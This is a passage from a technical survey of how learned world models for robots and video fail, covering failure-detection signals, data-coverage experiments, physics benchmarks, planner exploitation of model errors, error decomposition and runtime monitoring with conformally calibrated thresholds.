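On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, measured as the improvement over repeating the last frame. The next table gives the AUROC of the signals and some simpler measures for detecting two of the failure types.

| Measure | Actions ignored | Scene diverged |
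|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding difference $u_r$ | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability $u_f$ | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance $u_s$ | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals detect failures well but cannot be used to identify the type of failure. All three gave similar results, and the one designed for the encoder was slightly the best at detecting ignored actions. Scene motion alone was almost as good as the signals at detecting divergence. This may be partly because a rollout is defined as diverged if it is no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves.

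#### Retraining one part at a time

Retraining the parts separately gives better evidence of where a fault lies. In MMBench2, the 20 tasks with the most video supply 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the model further while sampling every task equally often instead of every frame. They did this for the encoder and decoder, for the predictor, or for both, with 30,000 extra steps for each part in every case. The table shows the average change from the original model.

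| Part with balanced sampling | Reconstruction (dB) | Action ratio $R$ | Rollout gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | +0.46 | +0.02 | +0.42 |
| Predictor | −0.01 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
| Both | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.88 |

Decibels measure image accuracy on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 0.88 decibels means about 18% less squared pixel error. Almost all of the improvement in the use of actions came when the predictor received balanced data, so the poor use of actions was a fault in the predictor.

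The ten held-back tasks were a stronger test. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and fine-tuned the model on each set. In the curiosity method, the program uses the model to simulate several action sequences, then carries out the one with the highest re-encoding difference to collect data where the model will probably fail. Task scores range from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

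| New data | Parts retrained | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Predictor only | 17.21 | −11.29 | Not reported |
| Random actions | All | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | All | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | All | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | All | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |

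New data for the predictor hardly helped when the encoder and decoder were left unchanged, because the model still drew the scenes incorrectly. Retraining the whole model on the same random actions raised the rollout gain by almost 14 decibels. The curiosity data brought the task score to about 90% of the level reached with expert or human data. These scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

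### Is coverage the cause?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. Their best evidence is that balanced sampling improved every measure without changing the architecture, and that a modest amount of new data made the model usable in unfamiliar environments. On four tasks, they also mapped the re-encoding difference against the positions covered by the training data and found that it was concentrated where data were sparse.

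However, the experiments compared datasets and never compared architectures or training objectives on the same data. They show that better data can repair these failures, but not that a different model would have failed in the same way. The number of training frames per task barely predicted failure, so a simple shortage of data per task can't be the whole explanation. Some tasks may need more data than others, though, and some frames may add more than others.

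In other cases, the problem seems to lie in the inputs or the objective. In the PhysiCalWorld experiments, the model needed a new input even though the training data covered the varied physics. Karmann and colleagues' work on synthetic Pong, described earlier, suggests a problem with the objective. LeWorldModel lost information about the ball with its default settings and recovered much of it with tuned ones. Hansen and Wang used simulated tasks, which were less likely to expose a missing input, and they leave open whether their findings apply to real robots with noisy sensors and hidden variables.

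The interventions described earlier can distinguish between these explanations for a particular fault, unless new data alone would remove the error and a new input or objective alone would too.

### Robot arms and the objects they touch

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on recordings of real robots picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The study gave each model the first image of a recording and the exact actions that followed, then compared the generated video with the recording.

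One of their measures matches visual features of the arm and of the handled object between the two videos and scores how closely their positions agree, from 0 to 100. Over the first 30 seconds of recordings from one robot, the Nano version of Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored lower for the object, both with the two kinds of robot and with human hands.

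The arm's motion is easier to predict because the commands largely determine where it goes. The object moves with the arm only if the gripper makes contact in the right place and holds on. In one example, the predicted arm motion scored 80.8, but the generated video showed a drawer still open that the real robot had closed.

This grouping suggests that the models handle contact badly, but it doesn't show why. Cameras don't measure grip force, so the models may be missing an input. Small objects are also harder to draw, and perhaps harder to match between videos. About 20% of the attempts in the training recordings for the robot that scored 89.4 and 45.4 were failed or poor, so a complete absence of failures can't explain those scores. GE-Sim 2.0, the model with the best alignment, receives the planned arm positions drawn onto the image, which may explain its alignment. But the models also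 differ in architecture and earlier training, so Duan and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

#### Predictions that assume success

A more controlled test keeps the scene fixed and changes only the action. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful robot demonstrations and altered the commands from a chosen moment onward, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They executed each altered sequence to check whether it really failed.

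They applied this to Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the average value it predicted was 0.601 for sequences that failed and 0.603 for matching sequences that succeeded. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.497, no better than guessing.

A model can learn to ignore actions for much the same reason as in the earlier case of a driver whose action always followed from the state. If each context $x$ in the recordings appears with only one action, $\pi(x)$, then a predictor $f(x,a)$ has the same training error as $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$, which ignores the action. Real networks may still learn to use actions, because similar contexts share information, but they can fit the data equally well without doing so.

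More demonstrations of the same kind do not close this gap. When Xu and colleagues trained the model further on its original data, the AUROC stayed at 0.495. When they added the altered sequences, both failed and successful, and kept the same architecture and objective, the AUROC rose to 0.743 and the average difference in value between success and failure rose from 0.003 to 0.282.

The kind of failure in the data also mattered. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered demonstrations that failed and another on 140 ordinary failures of the robot's own policy, with the same successful examples and training time. The difference in value was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. An altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success, so the outcome depends on the change in action. The two sets also differed in the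 type and timing of the failures, which may explain some of the result.

This evidence supports a more specific version of the coverage explanation, in which the model had plenty of data from these scenes but too few examples of different actions in the same scene. But the repair was incomplete. The model classed 38% of successful sequences as failures, up from 31%, and the AUROC on LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, stayed near 0.49.

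LIBERO-10 also shows why the engineer has to test successes and failures together. The repaired model gave a high value to only 2.5% of the failures there, but it also gave a low value to 99.4% of the successes.

The method worked on a physical arm that picked up a cup. Two tests included 30 failing sequences in total. A model trained further on successful demonstrations predicted a final image that looked like success for 27 of them, while the repaired model did so for 10.

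### A walker on slippery ground

When a walking robot's model fails, friction is a natural candidate for what the model is missing, and a simulator can vary it precisely. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied it for DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. They hypothesized that world models continue motion from positions and speeds alone, which they call kinematic, and neglect the forces that produce it.

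Their measure compares each predicted state with a simple continuation of the state before it:

$$\mathrm{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat{x}_{t+1} - \mathrm{kin}(\hat{x}_t)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ contains the walker's predicted height and vertical speed, and $\mathrm{kin}$ assumes that the speed is constant. The name stands for imagined kinematic-consistency error. A model that always predicted constant speed would score zero, so a low value doesn't show that a model is good. The useful test is whether the value changes when friction changes.

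Schäfer and colleagues tested 13 friction levels between 0.1 and 1.7. The real policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. Over 64 steps, halving the friction raised the measure by about 16% on average in the simulator. In the world model's rollouts, the estimated change was less than 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over 16 steps, friction had no clear effect in either the simulator or the model, because slipping takes several footfalls to build up.

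The flat curve is evidence that the rollouts did not respond to friction. It is weaker evidence that they were kinematic, because the measure of departure from constant speed was about 30 times as large in the rollouts as in the simulator.

The model may also have had no way to detect the friction. Each rollout started from only five observations, less than one full cycle of the walker's gait, and even a perfect model would give a flat curve if those observations looked the same on every surface. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose two further experiments. One adds friction to the observations, and the other lengthens the starting sequence from five steps to as many as 64. If the rollouts then change with friction, the original model lacked information, but if they stay flat, the model fails to use the information it is given.

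### Physics tests for video models

General video models often lack actions or a matching simulator, so researchers test them with pairs of matched scenes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics? (2026)* explains that IntPhys 2 pairs possible and impossible events to test models on four principles: objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Another test, MVP, uses two similar videos for which the same question has opposite answers, so a model can't score well from appearance alone.

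#### Where the error occurs

In a typical test, a model sees one video of a possible event and one of an impossible event, and passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the extra error was in the right place. They marked the image patches where the two videos differed because of the impossible event and compared the error there with the average over the whole frame.

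For a V-JEPA model early in its training on videos from cameras worn by young children, the results on 150 pairs were as follows.

| | Marked patches correct | Marked patches wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole frame correct** | 47 | 19 |
| **Whole frame wrong** | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the model passed on whole-frame error, 19 had no extra error at the impossible event. For those 19, an engineer who relied on the whole-frame average would credit the model with an expectation that the marked patches don't support. However, this was a weak model, which passed fewer than half the pairs on each measure. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

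In some cases the marked patches had more error in the possible video. Xu and Cai suggest that a moving object in the possible video may be harder to predict than its absence in the impossible one.

#### The Flip Test

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) test which outcome a video model predicts. They built 300 pairs of nearly identical first frames that lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a box that extends just under half its length over a table edge stays in place, and one that extends just over half falls. Each video model receives one frame with a neutral description and generates what happens next. Two other AI models then judge which outcome the video shows.

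A pair counts as solved only if both outcomes are correct. Random guessing therefore gives 25%, and predicting the same outcome for both frames gives 0%. The best of 11 models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, and no model exceeded 5.3% on the simulated scenes. Models that usually generate the same outcome for both frames would be expected to score this low, although unclear videos also count as wrong.

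A model could pass some pairs by reacting to every small change, so the test includes controls. Four frames show the object at equally spaced positions, and only the step from the second frame to the third crosses the point where the outcome changes. A vision-language model that answered in text changed its answer on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others. For the video models, the two rates differed by at most seven percentage points in either direction.

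Luo, Yu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the video models fail:

- **Information in the image.** A coding agent that measured distances in the frame located the tipping points closely. Passing its measurements to a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions. The image therefore contains the information, and the physics is easy once somebody has measured it.
- **Drawing the outcome.** When the prompt gave the correct outcome, the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Most of its failures were therefore not due to an inability to draw the right video.

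The remaining possible sources of the error are reading the decisive quantity from the image and working out its consequence. Supplying the outcome bypasses both steps, so the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Larger models, newer versions and models trained specifically on physical scenes did little better, which is some evidence that a general shortage of data isn't the cause. Luo, Yu and colleagues argue that next-frame prediction does not force a model to extract precise physical state. But they compared finished models with different training data, and few video collections are likely to contain many near-identical scenes with opposite outcomes. Training the same model on such pairs would test whether the objective or the data causes the errors.

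#### Objects that leave the picture

Image quality is a poor guide to whether a model keeps track of things out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core (2026)* examined objects that leave the frame and later return. When an object's state changed, the score for overall visual quality fell by only 0.029, even though the changed object degraded. The model that carried out camera movements best also returned the worst world state. Comparing the returning object with its correct state exposes a fault that an average over the frame can hide.

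### Accurate predictions from the wrong state

A model can also do well on its training task while relying on a description of the world that fails elsewhere. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) examined transformers trained on directions from taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. But the map reconstructed from their routes contained streets that do not exist, and the models did much worse when detours forced them off their planned routes.

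Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions accurately even in solar systems that it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

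where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would reproduce them, the result bore no resemblance to Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

Errors in the predicted positions would not have revealed this. Kepler's geometric rules also predict orbits accurately without using the concept of force. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so positions contain little information about the absolute size of the force. But on any single orbit the force points towards the sun and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, whatever the planet's mass, and the model could have learned at least that much from positions.

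Vafa and colleagues generalised the experiment into what they call an inductive-bias probe. It fine-tunes a model repeatedly on small artificial datasets in which the correct label depends only on the true state, and then examines how the model extends each dataset to new inputs. With a finite number of states and yes-or-no labels, the probe measures two quantities:

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{same state}),$$

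$$\text{D-IB} = P(\text{different predictions} \mid \text{different states}).$$

If the labels are assigned at random, two different states receive different labels half the time. A model that had learned the true states would therefore have an R-IB near 1 and a D-IB near 0.5. A model that always gave the same answer would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.

An ordinary probe checks whether a feature can be read from the latent state, while the inductive-bias probe checks whether the model relies on that feature when learning something new. In the board game Othello, the true state is the position of every piece, but Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on sequences of moves tended to group boards by their legal next moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal next move, so failing to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves need not increase training error.

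A robot's world model can also treat a full bottle and an empty one as the same state, because they look alike while they stand on a table. The model makes no error until the robot lifts one. An engineer who suspects such a gap can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the bottle's weight and test it on new scenes. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better probe scores also learned new tasks better when those tasks depended on the true state.

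## Judging whether an error changes the plan

Knowing what a model is missing does not show whether the gap affects what the machine does, because a planner uses predicted values only to compare plans. A small, rare error may therefore change the planner's choice even when a large one does not.

### How planners exploit errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true value of 10 points. Five of them use a feature that the model lacks, and the model overrates those five by 3 points each and values the other 95 correctly. The average error is 5 × 3/100 = 0.15 points. But the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is one of those five, so the error for the chosen plan is 3 points.

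Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10 points, and a model overrates five of them by 3 points. The planner chooses one of the five but loses nothing, because every plan is worth the same. If those five were really worth 8 points, the model would rate them at 11, and the planner would still choose one and lose 2 points. Now suppose the model overrates all 100 plans by 3 points. The average error is 20 times as large as when it overrates only five, but it does no harm because the ranking of the plans is still correct.

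To put this generally, let $V(p)$ be the true value of plan $p$ and $B(p)$ the amount by which the model overrates it. The chosen plan $\hat{p}$ has a predicted value at least as high as that of the best plan $p^*$, so $V(\hat p) + B(\hat p) \ge V(p^*) + B(p^*)$, and therefore

$$V(p^*) - V(\hat{p}) \le B(\hat{p}) - B(p^*).$$

The loss from choosing a plan cannot exceed the difference between the model's errors on that plan and on the best plan, so an error common to all plans cancels. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to show that the loss is at most twice the largest error on any candidate plan. The paper stresses the danger of overrated plans, but underrating the best plan can also cause a loss.

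A planner can find even very rare errors. LeWorldModel's planner scores 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total. If one plan in 1,000 used the missing feature, the average error in the example would be 0.003 points, but 9,000 random draws would have a 99.99% chance of including such a plan. In practice, later rounds sample around the plans that scored best, which further favours overrated plans.

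Errors without any pattern have a similar effect, known as the optimizer's curse or winner's curse. If the predicted values of 100 equally good plans have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction is on average 2.5 too high. With 1,000 plans, it is 3.2 too high. Good average accuracy does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate over randomly assigned treatments, but the treatment with the highest predicted value has no benefit.

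In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured exploitation by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of the search. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM as the world model, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plans from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

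Tian and colleagues traced the failures to faulty training labels. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model's validation loss looked normal, but the model predicted only half the distance an action moves the agent, which led the planner to choose oversized actions. After further training on corrected positions, the success rate was 82%.

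Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six the share was at most 8%. Replanning also helps. When the planner stopped after 10 rounds and was allowed to make a second plan, it solved 88% of the Wall problems.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that world models are almost always exploitable, meaning that they rate some policy above another when the reverse is true. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a model that doesn't rate every policy the same either ranks all policies correctly, including those that change over time, or reverses at least one pair. The theorem doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon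 within which reversals larger than a chosen tolerance cannot occur.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the planner uses its predictions to maximise reward, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. To demonstrate this, they adjusted a model's last layer to lower the planner's reward on a simulated cart-pole task without making the model's predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly.

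Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

You et al. found a similar mismatch in latent world models. Three models trained in the same way on PushT had nearly equal validation losses, but their planning success ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. Success had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of how well rollouts matched reality in the states the planner reached. These figures come from only three training runs per setting.

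### Errors that all plans share

Squared prediction error can be split into a part that all the candidate plans share and a part that differs between them. For $K$ plans from the same starting state, let $p_j$ be the latent state in which the model predicts that plan $j$ will end, $z_j$ the encoding of where it really ends, and $e_j = p_j - z_j$ the error. If $\bar{e}$ is the average error, then

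$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar{e}\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|e_j - \bar{e}\|^2.$$

The split is exact, because the deviations from the average sum to zero and the cross term vanishes.

The shared part of the error also matters. Adding the same number to every plan's value doesn't change the plans' ranking, but adding the same shift to every predicted state can. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second on ice and has to stop at a line 110 metres ahead. The model assumes a dry road.

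| Plan | Predicted stop | Real stop | Predicted squared distance to line | Real squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 25 m | 102 m | 7,225 | 64 |
| Drive 80 m, then brake | 105 m | 182 m | 25 | 5,184 |

The error is −77 metres for both plans, so all of it is shared. The planner still chooses to brake late and slides 72 metres past the line. A shared error has the same effect as moving the goal, in this case to a point 187 metres ahead.

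To see when this matters, let $d$ be the shared shift and $z_g$ the goal. Correcting the shift gives $c_j = p_j - d$, and

$$\|p_j - z_g\|^2 = \|c_j - z_g\|^2 + 2\,d^\top(c_j - z_g) + \|d\|^2.$$

When the planner compares plans $i$ and $j$, the term $\|d\|^2$ cancels, and the shift changes the difference between their squared distances by $2\,d^\top(p_i - p_j)$, since $c_i - c_j = p_i - p_j$. A shift perpendicular to every difference between the plans therefore does not change the ranking, however large it is. For instance, misjudging the car's sideways position by a metre in both plans would add 1 to both squared distances. A shift along those differences can reverse the ranking, as on the ice.

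### Repairing one part at a time

Min and colleagues used this split to find out which part of the error harms decisions. They tested each of four model families (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on four tasks (PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube). For each task, they ran 300 candidate action sequences from each of 256 new starting states, restoring the simulator to the same starting state for each sequence.

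They then used the real outcomes to repair the predictions in two ways. One repair corrected only the shared part, and the other corrected only the action-specific part. After each repair, they checked how well the planner's scores ranked the candidates by physical distance from the goal, and how close the 30 best-scoring candidates really came to it.

The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, repairing the action-specific part gave better results on both measures than repairing the shared part, although it left more squared error. The six were PreJEPA on PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher, DINO-WM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 on PushT and TwoRoom. Their rank correlation was 0.14 to 0.29 higher than after the shared repair. Of the other ten combinations, nine had at least one inconclusive comparison, and in the remaining one the action-specific part was larger. None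 of the ten showed a clear advantage for the shared repair.

DINO-WM on Reacher is an extreme case from an earlier sample of 64 starting states. The last column gives the average physical error of the 30 best-scoring candidates, in units of 0.05 radians.

| Repair | Squared error removed | Rank correlation | Physical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.633 | 1.265 |
| Shared part | 92.4% | 0.635 | 1.406 |
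| Action-specific part | 7.6% | 0.836 | 0.906 |
| Both | 100% | 0.700 | 1.406 |

Removing 92% of the error hardly changed the ranking. Perfect predictions did worse than the action-specific repair alone. This can happen because latent distance is an imperfect measure of physical distance from the goal, so a wrong prediction can partly compensate for a wrong score.

The shared repair needs only one true average for each starting state, while the action-specific repair needs the true outcome of every candidate relative to that average. The results therefore show which part would be more useful to correct, but not which is easier to learn. The sizes of the two parts also depend on the candidates. All 300 came from the last round of LeWorldModel's planner, and such candidates tend to resemble each other. In a separate test with four different action sequences per start, the action-specific part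 was larger in 15 of 16 combinations.

#### Where the shared repair was better

Min and colleagues found the opposite preference in an experiment with LeWorldModel itself. For 64 starts per task, they selected the 30 best-scoring candidates after each repair, averaged their actions and executed the result. The shared repair led to a smaller physical error on PushT and Reacher, while the results for TwoRoom and Cube were inconclusive. On PushT and Reacher, the 30 candidates also did better individually after the shared repair, so the averaging did not create the preference.

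The two experiments differ in their models, starting states and measures, so it is unknown why they disagree. One possible explanation, based on the formula for the shared shift, is that the shift is nearly perpendicular to the differences between plans wherever the shared repair helps little. Min and colleagues checked the angle, but it did not separate the six combinations from the other ten.

#### Attempts to train the repair

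A deployed robot doesn't know the real outcomes in advance, so training would have to reduce the action-specific error. Ordinary training seems to reduce mainly the shared error. Between the first and tenth epochs of LeWorldModel's training on TwoRoom, the shared error fell by 75% and the action-specific error by 30%, but the ranking of plans did not clearly improve.

Squared error can also reward a model for making all actions look alike. Suppose the predicted differences between plans have a cosine similarity of $c$ to the real ones and are $s$ times as large overall. The action-specific error, relative to the real differences, is then

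$$1 + s^2 - 2sc.$$

With $c = 0.3$, differences of the correct size ($s = 1$) give an error of 1.4, but shrinking them to $s = 0.3$ lowers the error to 0.91. Min and colleagues observed such shrinkage on PushT, where further training with squared error reduced $s$ from 0.71 to 0.25 in rollouts of 20 model steps, with no clear improvement in direction.

Six training objectives were compared in 72 runs, and three of them were then tested in closed-loop control with regular replanning. No added objective produced a confirmed gain over the same amount of ordinary training. On Reacher, one objective lowered the action-specific error by 8.4%, but success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5. On PushT, extra ordinary training alone lowered success from 89.1% to 82.4%. The case for repairing the action-specific part of the error therefore still rests on experiments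 that used the true outcomes.

### Measuring the error that affects the choice

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, offer a measure that works on the planner's scores instead of the latent states. A planner makes the same choice if somebody multiplies all the predicted costs by a positive number or adds a constant to them. They therefore find the scaling and constant that bring the predicted costs closest to the true ones, and call what is left over the decision-relevant residual. Relative to the spread of the true costs, it equals

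$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true costs among the plans from one starting state, provided that $\rho$ is positive. A correlation of 0.6 leaves a residual of 0.8, and one of 0.95 leaves 0.31.

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM received further training in 18 configurations. To compare models on equal terms, each planner's final candidates were frozen and all run in the simulator. On the data used to develop the method, prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, but the choice of plan clearly improved in only seven. In two of the 18, prediction error fell by the same 23%, but DINO-WM on PushT closed half the gap between its earlier choices and those made with the true outcomes, while LeWorldModel on Cube chose no better than before. Across independent test data, improvement in the choice had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the fall in the decision-relevant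 residual and 0.61 with the fall in prediction error.

An engineer can also use frozen candidates to judge a single pattern in the residuals. If the errors lie mostly along one latent direction, the engineer runs the candidates in a simulator, removes the error along that direction from each predicted end state, and scores the plans again. If the planner still picks the same plan, the pattern did not matter for that decision. If it picks another plan with a better physical outcome, the pattern was harmful. The test should cover many starting states and goals, because an error that is harmless for one goal can change the choice of plan for another.

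### When the score is at fault

Even perfect predictions do not help if the planner scores them badly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes a latent state that contains the relevant information from a latent distance that ranks plans correctly. Min and colleagues' results on Cube, where encodings of the real outcomes gave an uninformative ranking, may be an example of bad scoring.

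*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports a clearer case in TwoRoom. A retrained LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The predictor was an unlikely cause, because even 75 steps ahead its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner used predictions no more than 25 steps ahead. A linear probe also recovered the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$).

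The fault lay in the planner's use of latent distance as a measure of how far away the goal was.

| True distance between two positions | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly changes beyond a true distance of about 80 and falls slightly at the longest distances, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

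Singh then replaced the score and left the model unchanged. One new score measured the distance between positions that the probe decoded from the latent states. Another came from a small network trained to estimate how many steps separated two recorded frames. The table shows the share of goals reached at 100 steps for the retrained model and LeWorldModel's released weights.

| Score | Retrained model | Released model |
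|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

On the retrained model, the step estimate did best, although it predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the probe. Two positions on opposite sides of the wall can be close together but many steps apart, and the estimate was 24% higher for such pairs than for equally distant pairs in the same room. On the released model, the predictor was less accurate and its predicted states looked less like the real frames the small network had learned from, so the simpler score was more reliable.

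*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), Singh's earlier reproduction of LeWorldModel, found that one-step accuracy did not predict long-range success. In the later study, success at 100 steps followed the quality of latent distance exactly across four trained models. The least accurate predictor planned best, but the reported numbers don't establish Singh's broader claim that success is inversely related to accuracy. The evidence covers one simple environment and one training run per model, but it does show that a planner can fail even when the model's predictions are good and the latent state contains the information the planner needs.

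### Penalties on uncertain plans

The usual defence against exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning is the penalty described earlier, which subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of an uncertainty estimate $u$ from the predicted reward. *Dream-MPC* (2026) applies the idea during planning by lowering a plan's score when several learned estimates of its value disagree. *MOPO* (2020) proves that a policy trained with such a penalty does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. But the proof requires an uncertainty estimate that is never smaller than the model's real error, and ensemble disagreement isn't guaranteed to meet that requirement.

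Suppose plan $a$ is worse than plan $b$. With the penalty, the planner still prefers $a$ if

$$B(a) - B(b) > V(b) - V(a) + \lambda\,[u(a) - u(b)].$$

In the example where the five overrated plans are really worth 8 points, the left side is 3 and the difference in true value is 2, so the penalty must lower the five plans by more than 1 point relative to the others. If the ensemble's spread is 1 point wider on those plans, $\lambda = 2$ is enough. But if every member overrates them by the same 3 points, the spread is no wider there, and no value of $\lambda$ prevents the mistake. Raising $\lambda$ can make things worse when the better plans are less familiar, because the penalty then falls mainly on them.

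Tian and colleagues tried penalizing disagreement among five predictors on Wall. This raised success from 39% to 61%, but the model reached 82% after training on corrected positions. The predictors probably shared much of the error caused by the faulty labels.

Their own method reached 76% without new labels. A small network estimates which actions would connect successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match those estimates. But the method can do harm where exploitation is rare. With another model on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%. It also would not help on invisible ice, where the model predicts exactly the slowing that full braking produces on a dry road, so the actions and the predicted states agree.

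Checking the planner's own plans against their real outcomes can expose an error that all the predictors share. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) therefore trains the model on corrected versions of the trajectories that the planner proposes.

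## Warning of unsafe plans during operation

An engineer can check a planner's choices in a simulator by running every candidate plan, but a machine at work carries out only one. During operation, a runtime monitor has to estimate from the information at hand whether the next action is still safe. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a signal that a program can compute at every step, such as the latest prediction error or the disagreement within an ensemble.
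2. Calibrate a threshold for that signal on normal runs.
3. Decide what an alarm triggers, for example a stop or a switch to a more cautious controller.
4. Test the monitor in closed loop, where its interventions change what happens next.

The simplest monitor tracks the prediction error. Domberg and Schildbach, who detected the elbow fault and the struck quadcopter described earlier, suggest triggering an emergency stop when the error passes a threshold. They also raised gravity by 50% while a simulated walker was walking. The walker kept falling, and the error rose with each fall.

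Their robot arm experiment shows why the threshold is hard to choose. While the healthy arm was picking up a ball, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5. It then settled near 0.4 and rose only to about 1.0 after they tripled the elbow's gear ratio. A fixed threshold high enough to ignore the normal grasp would have missed the fault. A separate threshold for each phase of the task would have caught it. The error in predicted reward rose sharply, so monitoring that might also have caught the fault.

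Domberg and Schildbach also caution that a prediction error does not by itself mean danger. They suggest that a car could give less weight to errors along its direction of travel, which are fairly easy to correct, than to sideways errors. On ice, however, errors along the direction of travel are the dangerous ones, so the right weighting depends on the situation.

### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from normal runs without assuming any particular distribution of errors. The engineer records $n$ normal runs that the model did not train on and gives each run one score, such as its largest error. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

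$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 100 calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 96th smallest score. The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%.

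Scoring whole runs instead of single steps avoids two problems. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a run of 200 independent steps would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

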